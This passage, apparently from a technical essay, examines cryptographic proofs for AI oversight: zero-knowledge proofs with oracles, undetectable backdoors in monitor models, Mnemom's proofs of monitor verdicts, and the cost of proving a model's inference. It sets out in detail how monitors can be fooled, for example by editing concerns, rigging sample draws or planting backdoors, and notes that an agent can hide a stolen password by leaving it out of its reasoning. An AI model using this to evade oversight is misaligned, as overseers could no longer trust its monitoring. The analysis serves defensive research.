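| 011 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 100 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 101 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 110 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

None of the real rows is all zeros, so the claim is false. (A random table of this size has no such row about 34% of the time.) A cheating operator picks a label at random, here 101, and runs the honest operator's program with that label as the secret. Whenever the program queries the oracle about row 101, the operator intercepts the query and returns 0. The program then sends the customer the messages it would send if the claim were true.

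Now imagine a world in which row 101 really is all zeros. The claim is true there, and an honest operator sends the customer exactly the same messages. She should accept the claim in that world and reject it in the real one. But the oracle's answers are also the same in both worlds, except in row 101, so she can only tell the two apart by asking about that row. To ask, she has to know its label, which is the secret. Any protocol that protects her against the cheating operator must therefore lead her to the secret when the operator is honest. (With eight rows she could simply read the whole table, which is why the proof needs a large *m*.)

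This rules out zero knowledge and a weaker property called witness hiding, under which the verifier may learn something about the secret but cannot recover all of it. Chiesa and colleagues also show that, for large tables, three probabilities add up to at least 0.36: that an honest prover fails to convince the verifier, that a cheating prover succeeds, and that the verifier obtains a valid secret. The three therefore can't all be negligible.

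A second prover does not help. In debate, a proposed method for supervising powerful AI systems, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. If one of the two is honest, checking can take much less work. But if both models know the secret, the dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only one model knows the secret, its opponent and the judge can be treated as a single verifier, and the argument about the table applies again.

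The theorem shows that no method works for every computation with an oracle, but not that every such computation must leak its secret. A privacy officer's answers are far more predictable than random bits, and a private method might exist for some particular rule.

Fixed, self-contained rules are unaffected. Checking the toy rule's list of forbidden categories and its thresholds requires no outside answers, so the proof can cover the whole calculation. Chiesa and colleagues point to two systems, ZkAudit and OATH, that verify audits of private models or data when the audit is an ordinary computation. Running a monitor whose weights the operator has committed to is also an ordinary computation, although proving it takes a lot of computing power. But another company's model is an oracle if the operator can send it questions but cannot access its weights.

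### Getting the oracle to sign

The customer had to question the oracle herself because she had no other way to know that an answer was genuine. Chiesa and colleagues have the oracle sign each answer together with the question, so anyone with the public key can check the answer without asking the question again.

The operator runs the computation and keeps a record of every question, answer and signature. It then gives the customer a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret and a record for which the computation accepts and every signature is valid. It doesn't send her the record itself because the questions may contain the secret. Checking signatures is ordinary computation, so the proof no longer involves an oracle. To prove a false claim, the operator would have to forge a signature on an answer the oracle never gave. The construction works for every computation with an oracle, provided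 that secure hash functions exist, and the customer can check the proof quickly.

Such a proof still relies on trust in the signer. A physician can sign medical judgements and a laboratory can sign test results. For a database or a model, trusted hardware could compute the answers and sign them. The signer sees the questions, along with some or all of the confidential data. It must sign only genuine answers and keep the questions and its signing key private. If the signer is a privacy officer who works for the operator, the signature shows who gave the answer but doesn't make the answer more independent.

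The construction also assumes that the oracle gives one fixed answer to each question. A person may answer differently on another day, or if the operator rephrases the question. An operator could collect several signed answers and use the most convenient one, much as it could rerun a randomized monitor until one run missed the password. The signer could make this harder by numbering its answers for each session, so the customer would notice if some were missing.

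*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, for cases where the aim is to reduce the work of checking and not to keep anything secret. It applies to computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. To pass off a false result, the prover has to falsify more than that fraction, so the verifier can catch it by checking a random sample. The verifier also rewinds the prover to a saved state between questions so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier questions. In the paper's tests, the verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries for computations that used up to 67 million.

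This method suits oversight verdicts poorly. A single stolen password is enough for a verdict of "boundary violation", so one false answer among a thousand can change the verdict, and a customer who samples answers would have to check practically all of them. She would also need control over the machine that runs the prover, because the guarantee fails if the prover can store data anywhere she does not rewind. An operator could allow this for a model under test but is unlikely to allow it for its own systems.

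### A monitor with a hidden flaw

Suppose the record is complete and the rules require no human judgement. The operator proves that the monitor it committed to, with exactly those weights, read the session log and raised no concern about step 41. This proof can be valid even if somebody built the monitor to overlook that password, or if the monitor was built honestly but made a mistake.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can test the classifier's accuracy on applications the company has never seen. But the company may have added a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by altering an application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount. Random tests are very unlikely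 to include an application altered in this way.

The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such backdoors can be impossible to detect in practice. Any classifier can be backdoored so that someone who can only submit inputs and read the outputs cannot find even one input on which the original and the backdoored version differ. The paper also proves that a backdoor can be hidden from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data, but only for particular, fairly simple kinds of model, not for the large language models that might serve as monitors. In this second result, the dishonest company uses the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from.

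Later research has extended both the attacks and the defences. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) continues the work on attacks and reviews a 2024 extension to some language models, which depends on a cryptographic tool so inefficient that the attack remains far from practical. These results mean that a customer who inspects an untrusted party's monitor and finds nothing can't always treat this as evidence that it has no backdoor, though it doesn't follow that any given monitor probably has an undetectable one.

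A proof that the monitor ran correctly does not help her against the backdoor, because it shows only that the output came from the committed weights, and the backdoor is in those weights. If the operator committed to them before the session, she also knows that the operator did not swap monitors afterwards, which is useful but does not protect her from a backdoor that was already there.

One possible defence is to check each input for the trigger as it arrives, without judging the model as a whole. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this as a game. An attacker changes a function on a small fraction of inputs, including one trigger, and a defender has to tell the trigger from an ordinary input. The defender can take a few random examples of the function's behaviour, use them to predict the output for the input being checked,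 and repeat this with fresh examples. If most predictions disagree with the actual output, the defender rejects the input. The method works because small samples rarely include the inputs that the attacker changed.

This defence runs in a reasonable time when an efficient algorithm can learn the type of function from examples. The same paper shows that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size. The positive result also requires a randomly chosen trigger, because an attacker who could choose it could hide the backdoor too easily. An operator who wants to protect one favoured agent can choose the trigger, so an oversight customer could not rely on this result.

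The customer could also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. They start from an older technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs, perhaps including 17 + 25. To find that sum, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. She then asks for 77 + 65 and gets 42. The program never receives the original question, so it cannot single it out. Each of the three requests looks random and fails 15% of the time, so the result is wrong in at most 45% of runs. Repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes the error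 very small.

Addition allows this because the answer to one addition problem follows from the answers to others. The paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain simple yes-or-no functions, such as ones that depend on only a few inputs. The assumption is about the task, so the results hold even if the model was designed to be malicious. But detecting password misuse in a long session log may not be such a task. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that these techniques could work on real systems.

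The newest reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If the model can learn to recognize the trigger from those examples, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can learn to recognize it by running the same training. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's and defender's success rose together when the trigger was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard to learn.

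Kaneko's result does not contradict the one from 2022, which inserted backdoors in other ways. It also concerns identifying the trigger once the defender has examples of it, rather than detecting that a backdoor exists. It would help an honest operator whose training data an outsider had poisoned, but it would not protect a customer from an operator that trains the monitor itself, because that operator can also tamper with the random numbers or the weights.

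Goldwasser and colleagues consider proofs of training for this situation. The operator would prove that it correctly ran a standard training method, not just the finished monitor. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with them is enough to plant a backdoor. The verifier could supply these numbers, the operator could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

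More seriously, the method works only when the provider contributes nothing but computing power, because the customer needs a standard training procedure to check the proof against. If the operator also chooses the data and designs the procedure, as the developer of a specialized monitor normally would, a proof of training shows only that the operator followed its own procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues leave that case open. A customer could avoid the problem by insisting on a monitor from someone with no stake in the verdicts and using the proof only to check that the operator ran that monitor, but she would then have to trust the monitor's maker instead of the operator.

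## A working example: proofs of a monitor's verdicts

Mnemom, a small company in San Francisco, offers an oversight system that proves little more than that its rules were applied correctly. The system's monitor is a language model, and the company does not try to prove the model's work. A short program turns the model's observations into a verdict, and a zkVM proves that this program ran correctly. Nearly everything known about the product comes from Mnemom, mostly from posts by its developer, Alex Garden.

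### From reasoning to verdict

Each agent first gets an Alignment Card, a machine-readable list of what it may do, what it must not do and when it must involve a person. In *Building Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Garden gives the example of a support agent that may read tickets and draft replies but may not issue refunds or access payment data. Each agent sends requests to its language model through Mnemom's gateway, which passes each response on immediately and keeps a copy for analysis.

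The monitor then reads the agent's "thinking block", the reasoning that some models write before they answer. According to Mnemom's *Agent Integrity Protocol* (2026), the documentation for this part of the product, the monitor's prompt also includes a summary of the card, a list of hard limits and concerns, and the recent history of the session. In the documentation's sample record, the monitor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and the analysis takes 1.8 seconds.

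The monitor returns a list of concerns, each with a category, a severity and a description. In one of Garden's samples, the support agent considered using the payments system, and the monitor labelled this a "boundary violation". So Mnemom applies that label to forbidden plans as well as forbidden actions. But if the agent in the billing session had used the administrator's password without mentioning it in its reasoning, this monitor would probably have reported no concerns.

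The verdict rules are much like the toy rule, with thresholds, category weights and a provision for severe concerns. The monitor also writes its own verdict, but the program in the zkVM ignores it and recomputes the verdict from the concerns.

### The case for proving only the rules

In *The First Zero-Knowledge Proof of AI Safety Judgment*, Garden argues that proving the monitor's computation would cost too much and achieve too little. He estimates that a proof for a large language model costs $1,000 to $10,000 or more and takes hours. It would show that the model produced a certain output, but not that the output was correct. He compares his own proof to evidence that an auditor followed the stated method, which doesn't show whether the method catches every problem.

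Proving the rules costs far less than proving the model. Garden says the program takes about 10,000 processor cycles, and each proof takes under a second and costs about $0.005. He calls this more than six orders of magnitude cheaper, which is true only at the upper end of his estimate for the model. At $1,000 per model proof, the ratio is 200,000, a little over five orders of magnitude. He does not state the hardware or test conditions behind these figures.

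*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* describes a research framework that takes the same approach. It uses Lean 4, software that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the fixed computations around a language model, but it leaves the model itself unverified. Each certificate must also declare its remaining assumptions by type, and one type is answers from models or people. A similar declaration on Mnemom's certificates would help customers, because the monitor's output is an assumption and everything else depends on it.

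Mnemom's public descriptions are inconsistent about which zkVM makes the proofs. Garden names RISC Zero in the post on safety judgment and says that customers can check receipts in their browsers with a version of RISC Zero's verifier. He names SP1, a competing zkVM, in the post on trust infrastructure, as does the product's listing on Indexator, a software directory. The protocol's documentation names neither. Both zkVMs run RISC-V programs, so the cycle count doesn't show which one Mnemom uses, and Mnemom may have switched from one to the other. Customers need to know which zkVM it is because a verifier for one cannot check the other's receipts, and a fault in one may not affect the other.

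### Who supplies the observations

If the software company in the billing case ran this system, it could get a valid receipt for "clear" by deleting the concern about step 41 before the program ran. The proof shows that the rules were applied to whatever the operator supplied as the analysis model's findings. Garden describes this input as whatever the model found. He acknowledges that the model can miss a violation, misjudge its severity or invent a problem. He doesn't discuss an operator that edits the model's output, although he introduces the product as a way to avoid trusting the company that computes the verdict.

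A proof of the model's computation would expose an edited list of concerns, because the declared model did not produce that list. It would do nothing about an honest mistake, which needs a different remedy. Garden's argument that such a proof achieves little is therefore right about mistakes but wrong about editing, which most worries a customer who distrusts the operator.

The certificate that comes with each verdict has a related gap. It lists hashes of the monitor's inputs (the thinking block, the Alignment Card, the agent's declared values and the surrounding context) but no hash of the concerns the monitor produced, so it contains nothing equivalent to *K*₁, the commitment to the observations. The program in the zkVM receives the input hashes but, as Garden describes it, not the texts themselves, so it cannot recompute the hashes or check that the concerns follow from the texts.

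The rule parameters, such as the thresholds, are also private inputs to the program. The image ID fixes the program's code but not the parameters the operator supplies, so an operator could raise a threshold for one inconvenient session and still get a valid receipt. An advance commitment to the parameters, like *K*₂, would prevent this, but Garden does not say whether the receipt includes one.

A customer also cannot tell which model did the monitoring. The certificate names one, but Garden's list of the fields covered by the digital signature does not include the name. Companies can also run the check themselves with Mnemom's software. In the sample code for its Python package, *Agent Integrity Protocol*, whoever runs the check enters the model's name, the web address to contact and the access key. An operator could keep the name but enter the address of its own server, which returns an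 empty list of concerns every time.

Gopalakrishna calls the general problem the source-integrity gap. His own gateway relies on the committed value being right, and Proof of Execution, a system he reviews, relies on a trusted component to record the agent's actions correctly. Mnemom's customer has to assume both that the list of concerns is right and that Mnemom's gateway recorded the agent's actions correctly.

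For the five claims behind an honest verdict, the position is as follows.

| Claim | Evidence from Mnemom | What the customer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A hash of each thinking block the monitor received | That every request went through the gateway and the reasoning mentioned what mattered |
| Observation | The name of a model | That this model ran and nobody edited or selected its output |
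| Application | A receipt for every violation and a sample of other verdicts | That the operator used the agreed rule parameters, and that it applied the rules correctly where there is no receipt |
| Reporting | A signature on each verdict | That the operator issued a verdict for every thinking block |
| Retention | Linked hashes and a hash tree | That Mnemom, which publishes the tree's root itself, shows everyone the same one |

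The system still makes some kinds of cheating riskier. The operator signs a hash of the thinking block along with the verdict. If a court later obtains the block, it can confirm that the text is the original and rerun the declared monitor on it. If the monitor then prominently reports a stolen password, that would be strong evidence against the operator, though not conclusive, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt.

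### One verdict in ten

Mnemom proves every boundary violation but only a random 10% of the other verdicts. This suits an agent's owner who wants to dispute an accusation, since every accusation comes with a proof that the rules led to it. It is much less useful to the customer in the billing case. She has most reason to doubt a "clear" verdict, because the operator would publish a suppressed violation as "clear", and such a verdict has only a 10% chance of being selected for proof.

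Suppose the operator has published "clear" *k* times when the observations called for "boundary violation", and the system selects each of these verdicts independently with probability 0.1. The system misses all of them with probability 0.9^*k* and selects at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^*k*. The last column of the table shows how many times, on average, an operator that could secretly repeat the draw would have to do so before the draw missed every false verdict.

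| False verdicts *k* | Chance that at least one is selected | Average draws until all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 65% | 2.9 |
| 22 | 90% | 10 |
| 44 | 99% | 103 |

The sample works best against an operator that cheats often. Mnemom combines verdicts into a public trust score for each agent, rated from AAA to CCC like a bond, and an "integrity ratio" makes up 40% of the score. If this ratio is the share of clean verdicts, an operator would have to falsify 44 of 1,000 verdicts to raise it by 4.4 percentage points, and the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. But the operator in the billing case needs to hide only one violation to get its contract renewed, and it has a 90% chance of succeeding.

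A higher sampling rate would help, and on Mnemom's figures it would be cheap. Proving 10,000 verdicts would cost $50, compared with $5 for a tenth of them. If an operator falsified five verdicts a month, a sample would need to cover about 37% of all verdicts to have a 90% chance of including at least one false one. At half a cent per proof, a customer with a valuable contract could reasonably ask for a proof of every verdict, so neither side would have to worry about how the sample is drawn.

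### Keeping the operator out of the draw

These percentages hold only if the operator can neither choose nor predict the sample. Garden says that the system decides which verdicts to prove only after the analysis is complete, so the analysis software cannot predict the choice. This is a sensible precaution against a faulty or compromised monitor, but the operator controls both the analysis and the draw. The operator could exclude the false verdicts by hand, use random numbers it already knows, or repeat the draw until the sample contains no false verdicts. Even with 44 false verdicts, 103 attempts would take a computer almost no time.

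Kroll and colleagues' remedy for the visa lottery is to use a seed that comes partly from outside the authority. The same remedy works here if the steps happen in the right order.

1. At the end of each day, the operator publishes a hash that commits it to a numbered list of all the day's verdicts, along with the observations and rule parameters behind each one.
2. At a fixed time afterwards, a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers, issues a number ρ.
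3. Everyone computes H(ρ, *i*) for each verdict number *i*. If the result is divisible by 10, the operator has to prove verdict *i*.
4. The operator delivers the receipts by a deadline, and the customer counts a missing receipt as a failure.

If the beacon published ρ before the operator had committed to the list, the operator could work out which numbers would escape selection and assign them to the false verdicts. If the list contained only verdicts, the operator could wait to see which were selected and then invent observations to match. Without the deadline, an operator that could not prove a false "clear" might claim that its proving software had broken down. The beacon must also be independent of the operator. For example, several organizations could jointly generate each value of ρ.

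The operator could retry in private if the sample were derived from the hash of the list, as a zkVM derives its questions, though that might seem simpler. With ten false verdicts, the operator would escape detection in 35% of draws. After a bad draw it could change a timestamp in the list and compute the hash again, and it could expect to succeed by about the third attempt.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a proposal for checking what AI hardware is used for, follows the same order. Devices that tap the network first capture the evidence and commit to it, and a separate system later evaluates random samples of the committed records. The evaluation would run on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature. Mnemom's gateway also captures the evidence, but Garden doesn't mention outside randomness or committing to the day's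 verdicts before the sample is drawn.

Even a perfect draw catches an operator only if it leaves the observations alone and publishes a verdict that does not follow from them. An operator that expects a check would edit the observations before committing to them, which is no harder than changing the verdict. Each of its false verdicts would then have a valid proof, so the chance of detection would be zero for any *k*. Catching this operator would require checking the monitor's own work in the drawn sessions, for example by having an outsider who has the thinking block repeat the run.

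### Concessions and missing audits

Mnemom discloses several other limits. It warns in its documentation that sophisticated adversarial text can fool the monitor and that the product can't analyse models that do not reveal their reasoning. The system detects prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text the agent will read, but doesn't stop those instructions from reaching the agent. It works between an agent's turns and cannot interrupt a response in progress. Garden adds that a compromised operator could publish a different root for the hash tree, and proposes recording the root on a blockchain in future work.

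No one outside Mnemom appears to have tested the proof system, the verdict rules or the cost figures, or done a security audit of them. The 539 tests that Mnemom reports for its two software packages are its own. The company has published its code under an open licence, so an outsider could audit it, but few people seem to have looked. In March 2026, the most popular projects on Mnemom's GitHub page had seven stars each (users star a project to bookmark it). Mnemom's profile on DEV Community, a site for programmers, lists one employee.

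Outsiders can trace version 0.5.0 of the Python package to its public source code without relying on Mnemom. The package comes with a signed statement, recorded in a public log, that GitHub's servers built it from a particular version of that code. The statement does not cover the gateway, which runs on Mnemom's own account with a hosting provider, so customers of the hosted service have no comparable evidence of which code handles their agents' reasoning.

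## The cost of proving what the monitoring model said

A proof of the monitor's own run would show if an operator had edited the list of concerns. In early 2026, Garden left such proofs out of Mnemom's product, expecting each to cost $1,000 or more and take hours. Results from later that year suggest that a proof for a small monitor could cost about a cent, but none of the new systems does quite what the customer in the billing case needs.

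### Turning a model's run into equations

The operator commits to the monitor's weights *W*, the billions of numbers learned in training. It then claims that the model with these weights, given the session log *x* and a random seed *r*, produced the list of concerns *y*. A zkVM could prove this in principle, but it would have to record every processor cycle of an enormous computation. Specialized systems avoid this by proving the model's arithmetic directly.

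Most of that arithmetic consists of matrix products, in which each output is a long sum of inputs multiplied by weights. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990, lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Take the inputs (3, 1, 4, 2) and the weights (2, 5, 1, 3). The products are 6, 5, 4 and 6, so the operator claims a sum of 21. It splits each list into halves and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its counterpart in the second. The lines are 3 + *X* and 1 + *X* for the inputs, and 2 − *X* and 5 − 2*X* for the weights. At *X* = 0 they give the first halves of the lists, and at *X* = 1 the second halves. The operator then sends the customer

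*g*(*X*) = (3 + *X*)(2 − *X*) + (1 + *X*)(5 − 2*X*) = 11 + 2*X* − 3*X*².

She checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 11 + 10 = 21, then picks a random number, say 5, where *g*(5) = −54. The lines at *X* = 5 give the shorter lists (8, 6) and (−3, −5), and 8 × (−3) + 6 × (−5) is also −54, so the claim about four products is now a claim about two. Another round leaves a single product. Each round halves the lists, so lists of 4,096 numbers take twelve rounds.

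Suppose the operator claims 22 instead. It needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22, such as 11 + 3*X* − 3*X*². At *X* = 5 this gives −49, so the operator has to defend the false claim that the shorter lists give −49. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so if the customer picks from about 2¹²⁴ numbers, a false claim will almost certainly still be false in the last round, when she checks the one remaining product against the commitments.

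Weighting the outputs randomly turns a whole matrix product into one such sum. Each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs, so the prover can work backwards from the model's reply to the session log.

Between the matrix products, a model applies functions such as exponentials, which can't be computed exactly with a few additions and multiplications, so provers use lookup tables for them. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries each, and its table for the exponential covers inputs from −8 to 8. The prover shows that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

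*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) makes this check by comparing two sums of fractions at a random number *Z*. If the prover looked up entry 5 twice and entry 9 once, the lookups add up to 2/(*Z* − 5) + 1/(*Z* − 9). The fractions for the table's entries, each multiplied by the number of times the prover says it used that entry, must add up to the same total. A value that isn't in the table, such as 7, adds a fraction that no entry can match. But the arithmetic is modulo a prime *p* of about two billion, so a false value looked up exactly *p* times would add zero to the sum and go undetected. A proof for a text of 4,096 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) makes about 108 billion lookups, which is enough for this to happen. *Sable* therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups, each too small to contain the same false value *p* times.

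The operator commits to the weights only once per model. For FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, this takes about 39 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). That commitment hides the weights, but it can be used for only roughly 16 million requests. Sable's commitment is an ordinary Merkle root, which has no such limit and which anyone can recompute if the model's weights are public. If the weights are not public, the customer has to get the commitment from someone she trusts to vouch for it, as Ticong points out in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. She faces the same problem with a zkVM's image ID.

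### What the proofs cost

The table lists the main measurements. They come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so the times are not directly comparable.

| System | Status | Model | Hardware | Work proved | Proving time | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Peer-reviewed | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes |
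| NanoZK (2026) | Accepted conference paper, one author | GPT-2 variant of width 128 | One CPU | One layer | 94 s | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Preprint, one author | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Company prototype | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | One H100 GPU | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 223 s | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Preprint, one author | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | One RTX 6000D GPU | 153 spot checks on one reply | 450 s | Intended, but proof incomplete |

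zkLLM is the usual reference point for older costs. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, repeat an estimate that it would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply, after 23 days of commitments. The estimate multiplies zkLLM's 803 seconds of proving and 986 seconds of commitment by 2,000. But a model needs only one commitment, and once the reply exists, a single pass over the whole text gives the model's prediction at every position. The 18 days apply only to a prover that starts again for each token.

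Solberg compares the systems by proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on its 32-billion-parameter model. Sable is faster partly because it ran on a faster GPU, and perhaps partly because it doesn't hide the weights, as zkLLM does. FlashProve also hides the weights and takes 0.56 picoseconds. That figure counts only the roughly 16 billion parameters that its mixture-of-experts model uses for each token.

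NanoZK's figures are less informative about practical monitors. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers, while models with 8 billion parameters are typically about 4,096 wide and have about 32 layers. Even the 14-minute figure for the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, is a projection.

Proving still takes far more computing time than running the model. Solberg puts Sable's proving time for a 32-billion-parameter model at 41 to 50 times what his own engine takes to run the same model, and at about 90 times what a standard engine using 8-bit numbers takes. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times the GPU time of a standard engine.

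Some other systems are much slower. Citing Anthropic's paper, Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same Maverick model. Karvonen and colleagues cite another system that took 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. The start-up Attestable claims speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks alpha results.

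### An estimate for a small monitor

Suppose the monitor has 8 billion parameters and reads 2,000 tokens, for a product of 1.6 × 10¹³. The proof would take about 480 seconds at zkLLM's rate and about 8 to 12 seconds at Sable's rates. At Solberg's GPU price of $2.50 an hour, the proof at Sable's rates would cost between half a cent and one cent, about what Garden quotes for proving the verdict rules alone.

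This estimate extrapolates across model sizes and hardware, and the true figure could be several times higher. Sable's lowest rate comes from proving four texts together, and some of the proving work doesn't shrink with the model. On a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3.3 billion parameters per token, Sable's rate rose to 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds, partly because the proof has to cover all 30.5 billion weights.

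Even so, this estimate is far below Garden's. For $1,000, an operator could rent Solberg's GPU for 400 hours. Garden's figure may suit a much larger model or one of the slower systems, but zkLLM's 2024 rate already implied that a proof for a monitor of this size would take minutes. Cost alone is therefore no longer a good reason to leave a small monitor's output unproved.

The proof systems differ in what they keep secret. Sable hides nothing, and its proofs reveal values from inside the computation. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would give away a secret model's weights, and he intends the system for auditors and for models whose weights are public. FlashProve hides the weights, but anyone checking a proof needs the model's input and output. A monitor's input is the session log, which the customer may not be allowed to read because it could contain other customers' data. NanoZK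 would let the operator keep the log private and show only a cryptographic commitment to it, but Wang has not shown this working on a model of useful size.

The estimate also assumes that the operator has the monitoring model's weights. Mnemom's sample monitor is Claude Haiku 4.5, so only Anthropic could prove its runs, and Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services. FlashProve also couldn't handle the 8-billion-parameter example, because it accepts only mixture-of-experts models and at most 1,024 tokens. Sable can handle 16,384 tokens but runs out of GPU memory on a 32,000-token log. The operator would have to split long sessions, and a monitor that reads them in pieces could miss a violation that is only apparent from the whole session.

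FlashProve's proofs also take time to check. Each is about 19 MB and takes 17 seconds to verify on 24 processor threads. For 10,000 verdicts, the customer would have to download 188 GB and take 47 hours to check them. She could instead collect all the proofs and verify a random few. The operator couldn't tell which ones she would choose, so it couldn't rig the draw as it could in Mnemom's scheme.

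### The model that is proved and the model that runs

Language models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of every step. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum, and the order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model gave 80 different replies to the same prompt across 1,000 runs, even though it was set to always pick the highest-scoring token.

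A proof needs a function with exactly one correct output. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with an integer version, which uses only whole numbers and fixed rounding rules and is a slightly different model. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version agreed with the original about the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Ticong reports that Anthropic also scored 192 replies from the ordinary floating-point model, and that each contained at least one token that was not the integer model's first choice.

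Such differences are harmless in most text, because many words would do equally well, but they matter more when a verdict depends on thresholds. Suppose the monitor in the billing session is rating the severity of the stolen password. The floating-point version gives the digit 3 a score of 7.02 and the digit 2 a score of 7.00, so it writes 3. In the integer version, rounding shifts the scores to 6.99 and 7.01, so the monitor writes 2. Under the toy rule, this changes the verdict from "boundary violation" to "clear".

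An honest operator that runs the floating-point monitor may be unable to prove the verdict it published. A dishonest one could run both versions and publish whichever result it prefers, if the contract allows it. The obvious remedy is to name the integer model as the monitor in advance and take every verdict from it. This is easier for a monitor than for a chatbot, since no user is waiting for the reply. The integer model need not be slow either. Solberg's engine for it generates text about as fast as a standard 8-bit engine when handling one request at a time, and at 79% of the standard engine's speed when handling 32 at once.

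But somebody would have to test how well the integer monitor catches violations. Solberg reports that integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Those scores don't show whether the integer versions would still detect a stolen password in a log.

The two systems also differ in what they prove about the reply. Sable can prove that the monitor drew its random choices from a seed that depends on a number supplied by the client. That would stop an operator from rerunning the monitor until it missed the password, provided the operator gets only one number per session. Sable's proof also covers the rule for when the reply ends. FlashProve does not check random choices, and by default each proof covers only one token. An optional setting checks every token but accepts some that were not the model's first choice,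 so an operator might be able to choose between two nearly tied severities. FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short, so an operator could end the list of concerns after step 12, before the password appears, unless the verdict program rejects lists without a proper ending.

### Spot checks that tolerate small changes

*FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), uses the ordinary floating-point engine instead of the integer model. Software records the engine's intermediate results while it answers the request. Afterwards the prover commits to the record and proves a random sample of the steps, showing that each recorded output follows from the recorded inputs, within the rounding error expected from the hardware. Small errors do not build up, because every step starts from the engine's own recorded inputs.

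By default, the method guarantees only that less than half of the computation is wrong and that less than half of the generated tokens break the rule for choosing them. With *k* samples, the chance of catching an operator that falsified half the steps is 1 − 2^−*k*. Song takes 105 samples from each of three pools, enough to keep the risk of undetected cheating below 2⁻⁴⁰ even if the operator makes 2⁶⁴ attempts.

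These limits are acceptable for the cheating Song has in mind, where a provider saves money by running a smaller or compressed model, because that makes most of the computation wrong. The same check would expose an operator that routinely ran a cheaper monitor than the one it declared.

Suppose the operator in the billing case wants to change one digit in a 60-token list of concerns, and one pool of 105 samples, drawn at random with repeats, covers the list. Even if the customer rejected the proof whenever a sample hit the altered digit, there would be a 17% chance, or (59/60)¹⁰⁵, that every sample missed it. In the publicly checkable version, a hash of the operator's own commitments determines the samples, so the operator could change a random value in those commitments and retry in private until the samples missed the digit. This would take about six attempts on average. A second version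 prevents this by using an outside seed, but it takes only 153 samples in total. If a third of them covered the reply, they would miss the altered digit 42% of the time.

Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system is not designed to catch. For a reply this short, the prover could check every token. Lowering the limits is also possible, but at a limit of one tenth, the number of samples rises from 315 to 2,073 and proving takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

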